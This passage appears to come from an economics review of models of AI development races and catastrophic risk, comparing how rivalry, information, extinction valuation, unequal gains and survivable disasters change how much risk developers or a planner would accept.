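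Tan's most troubling result concerns players who trust their own systems more than their rivals'. If a player thinks its own system is 90% safe and the rival's only 85%, deploying first appears to prevent a five-point rise in risk, which is worth 5 when D is 100. That is more than the investment cost, so the player would deploy even for no prize. A worse catastrophe gives this player more reason to hurry, whereas in Jones's models a higher value of life always makes the planner more cautious when AI brings only extra consumption.

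### How far rivals go

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that advance together and decide when to stop. Stopping is permanent, and the hazard depends on the more advanced firm and lasts only while that firm advances. The model comes from the economics of patent races, as do several others that *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) lists, so it is more independent of Jones than most models are. But Fudenberg and Koh follow Jones in giving catastrophe a payoff of zero.

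If each firm sees at once when the other stops, neither goes beyond the point where

percentage gain in its profit from advancing = hazard.

Jones's stopping rule has the same form, with the gain in utility in place of the gain in profit. But part of a firm's gain is business taken from its rival, which adds nothing to the two firms' combined profit. In one numerical example from the two-firm model, the prize grows by 30% per unit of technology, and the hazard starts at 20% and rises. A single owner of both firms would stop when the hazard reached 30%, after a total risk of 22%. If getting ahead also wins a firm a larger share of the prize, the total risk is between 44% and 78% in every equilibrium.

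A higher hazard lowers both limits. Doubling it at every level of technology reduces them to 37% and 63%. Under competition, a higher hazard therefore still lowers the range of possible outcomes, but the outcome itself may not fall, because the old and new ranges overlap and the model doesn't determine where in a range the firms will end up.

This restraint depends on how quickly each firm learns that its rival has stopped. If the news travels slowly, a firm that stops loses ground while the hazard continues. When the delay is long enough, there is an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and catastrophe is certain. If the firms have little trust that their rival is rational, every equilibrium ends this way. With moderate trust, somewhat faster detection can even do harm, because each firm then loses little by waiting for proof that the other has stopped first. Fudenberg and Koh quote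 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2026 that he would probably support a pause if every competitor paused, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who agreed but doubted that anyone could enforce it.

Other kinds of information can make a race more dangerous. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams, each of which draws a skill level at random between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest skill minus safety wins, and its AI is safe with probability s. A planner who controlled every team would set s to 1 and face no risk, so all the risk in the model comes from rivalry.

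Let e measure how much a team minds losing, with e = 1 if it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When no team knows its own skill or its rivals', cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and each extra win is worth s × e. The cut also adds a disaster risk of ε in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the added risk balance at s = μ/(en), so the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en.

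| What teams know | 2 teams, μ = 1 | 5 teams, μ = 1 | 2 teams, μ = 10 | 5 teams, μ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill | 50% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 67% | 83% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 10% | 22% |

*Chance of disaster when e = 1, from the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues.*

Knowing more about skill never lowers the risk in this table, whereas in Fudenberg and Koh's model, learning promptly that a rival has stopped makes restraint possible. A call for "transparency" between AI companies should therefore specify what the companies should disclose.

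More teams usually raise the risk of catastrophe, but not when each team knows only its own skill and skill matters much more than corner-cutting. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is unlikely to win against many others. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also find that dividing an industry among more firms raises the risk, because each firm moves resources from safety to speed. Above a critical number of firms, they race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value. Dziuda told the University of Chicago Harris School (2026) that they do so "because other firms are racing", since a catastrophe would hit a firm just as hard if it had stayed out.

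The effect of giving every firm more resources reverses at the same critical number of firms. Below that number, extra resources can make AGI safer when it arrives, and above it they make AGI more dangerous. A limit on computing power could therefore backfire in an industry with few firms, a possibility that a model with one planner can't represent.

### Extinction as the sum of individual deaths

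Jones's planner counts extinction only as the sum of individual deaths. One way to relax this is to let extinction be x times as bad as losing the future that everyone would have had without AI. If U₀ is the value of that future and U₁ its value with AI, the cutoff becomes

δ* = (U₁ − U₀)/(U₁ + (x − 1)U₀).

| How bad extinction is, x | 10% growth, γ = 1 | 10% growth, γ = 2 | Infinite consumption and halved mortality, γ = 2 |
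|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 53% | 9.3% | 47% |
| 1 (Jones) | 36% | 4.9% | 30% |
| 2 | 22% | 2.5% | 18% |
| 10 | 5.4% | 0.5% | 4.2% |

The first row is there because of Chevalier's suggestion that people may regard extinction as less bad than the sum of the deaths.

The numbers change a great deal, but for any fixed x, the cutoff still rises with the ratio U₁/U₀, as it does in Jones's original formula. Anything that raised or lowered his cutoff through that ratio, including curvature, faster growth and longer lives, therefore still moves it in the same direction.

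The assumption matters most for the medical argument, because Jones's point that lower mortality and extinction risk are in the same units requires a death to count the same in both. If extinction is ten times as bad as the sum of its deaths, the lower bound on the cutoff falls from 25% to about 3%. A planner with log utility who holds this view accepts roughly the same risk for 10% growth as a planner with γ = 2 who only adds up the deaths.

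### Who gains and who bears the risk

Extinction would kill everyone, but the gains from AI may not reach everyone. Even if all incomes grow equally, people start from different incomes, and Jones expects the poor to accept that risk more readily. His adoption formula shows how much rich and poor would differ in this willingness.

| Consumption today (US average = 1) | Highest risk worth taking for 10% growth, γ = 2 |
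|---|---|
| 0.25 | 21% |
| 0.5 | 10% |
| 1 | 4.9% |
| 2 | 2.4% |
| 10 | 0.5% |

At a risk of 8%, the second group would vote for the AI and the average American would vote against it. The table stops at a quarter of US consumption because, with γ = 2, utility is below zero for anyone who consumes less than a seventh of the US average, or about $5,700 a year. Under the formula, such a life is worse than death, yet many people live on less than that and clearly consider their lives worth living. The direction of Jones's claim is plausible, but his formula can't give the size of the effect for the poorest people, whom the claim concerns most.

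The gains may also go mainly to those who own the AI. Suppose everyone starts at the US average, a tenth of people get 10% growth, and the rest stay at 2%. The highest risk the planner would accept then falls from 4.9% to 0.5%. Even infinite consumption for that tenth would justify a risk of only 0.8%, because their utility soon reaches its ceiling. The other nine tenths have no reason to accept any risk. With log utility, however, infinite wealth for a few outweighs almost any danger to everyone, which is another reason to doubt log utility here.

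Sharing the gains makes the planner willing to accept more risk, since the same growth then does more good. But it should make rivals more careful, because in Tan's model a rival has less to fear from losing if the loser receives part of the prize. With the numbers used above, guaranteeing the loser 48% of the prize would delay deployment until a planner would approve of it. A treaty could guarantee this share through a windfall clause, which commits the winner to give away part of its profits.

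### When growth and danger rise together

Jones expects AI that brings faster growth to be more dangerous, but he sets growth and risk separately in his calculations. To see the effect of this, suppose a planner with γ = 2 thinks an AI is equally likely to be modest, bringing 4% growth, or powerful, bringing 10%. The average risk of extinction is 3%, and refusing the AI is worth 325.

| | Risk of 3% in either case | Risk of 6% if powerful, none if modest |
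|---|---|---|
| Value of adopting before the planner knows which | 327.4 | 327.3 |
| Value if the AI turns out to be modest | 323.3 | 333.3 |
| Value if it turns out to be powerful | 331.4 | 321.2 |

Before the planner knows whether the AI is powerful or modest, the correlation between risk and growth hardly matters, and adopting is slightly better either way. Once the planner knows, it should adopt only the powerful AI if risk and growth are unrelated, and only the modest AI if they rise together. In the second case, evidence of faster growth is a reason to stop.

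With log utility, the correlation between growth and risk can change the decision even before the planner learns anything. Suppose that AI is equally likely to bring 10% growth or no extra growth, and that the average risk is 20%. Refusing is worth 350. Adopting is worth 360 if the risk is the same in both cases, but 340 if all of it falls in the case with 10% growth. The effect is larger than with γ = 2 because the best outcome is worth far more than the others under log utility, so it matters more whether the risk falls on that outcome. With γ = 2, utility has a ceiling, so all the surviving outcomes have similar values.

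### Catastrophes that people survive

A failed AI might wreck the economy without killing everyone. The next table applies Jones's adoption model to such failures. If the AI succeeds, it brings 10% growth. If it fails, consumption falls at once and then grows at the ordinary 2%, except in rows labeled as such, where it returns fully to its old path.

| What failure does | Highest acceptable chance of failure, γ = 1 | γ = 2 |
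|---|---|---|
| Kills everyone | 36% | 4.9% |
| Halves consumption for 20 years, then full recovery | 95% | 55% |
| Halves consumption, no catching up | 85% | 40% |
| Cuts it by 90% for 50 years, then full recovery | 73% | 7.9% |
| Cuts it by 90%, no catching up | 63% | 6.9% |
| Cuts it by 95%, no catching up | 57% | 3.4% |

*Calculated from Jones's formula, with no deaths except in the first row.*

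Greater curvature lowers the acceptable risk in every row, so the effect has the same sign for survivable catastrophes, but it is much larger for deep collapses than for shallow ones. With γ = 2, a recovery after fifty years hardly helps, because most of the harm comes in the first decades, when people are poorest. The acceptable risk is lower in the last row than in the first, so the planner would prefer extinction to a 95% fall in consumption. This is the same flaw that makes the formula treat very poor people's lives as worse than death. A model of partial catastrophes needs a utility function that is credible at low incomes, whereas the debate about extinction has mostly concerned high incomes.

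Survivors can also learn from a disaster, and many people hope that a limited one would persuade AI developers to slow down. In Tan's model, such a warning would shrink the range of prizes that starts a race, but it wouldn't end the race. If a disaster convinced both players that their systems were 30% safe instead of 90%, the prize at which they start to race would triple, from 1.1 to 3.3, which is still far below what a planner would require. Tan predicts that developers wouldn't slow down, because the winner would still take everything, but the model doesn't quite imply this. Liability is also a more practical deterrent here than for extinction, since a regulator can require a deposit in proportion to a finite loss. Tan finds that the deposit would have to be twice the loss to each player, so that whoever deploys first takes account of the harm to both.
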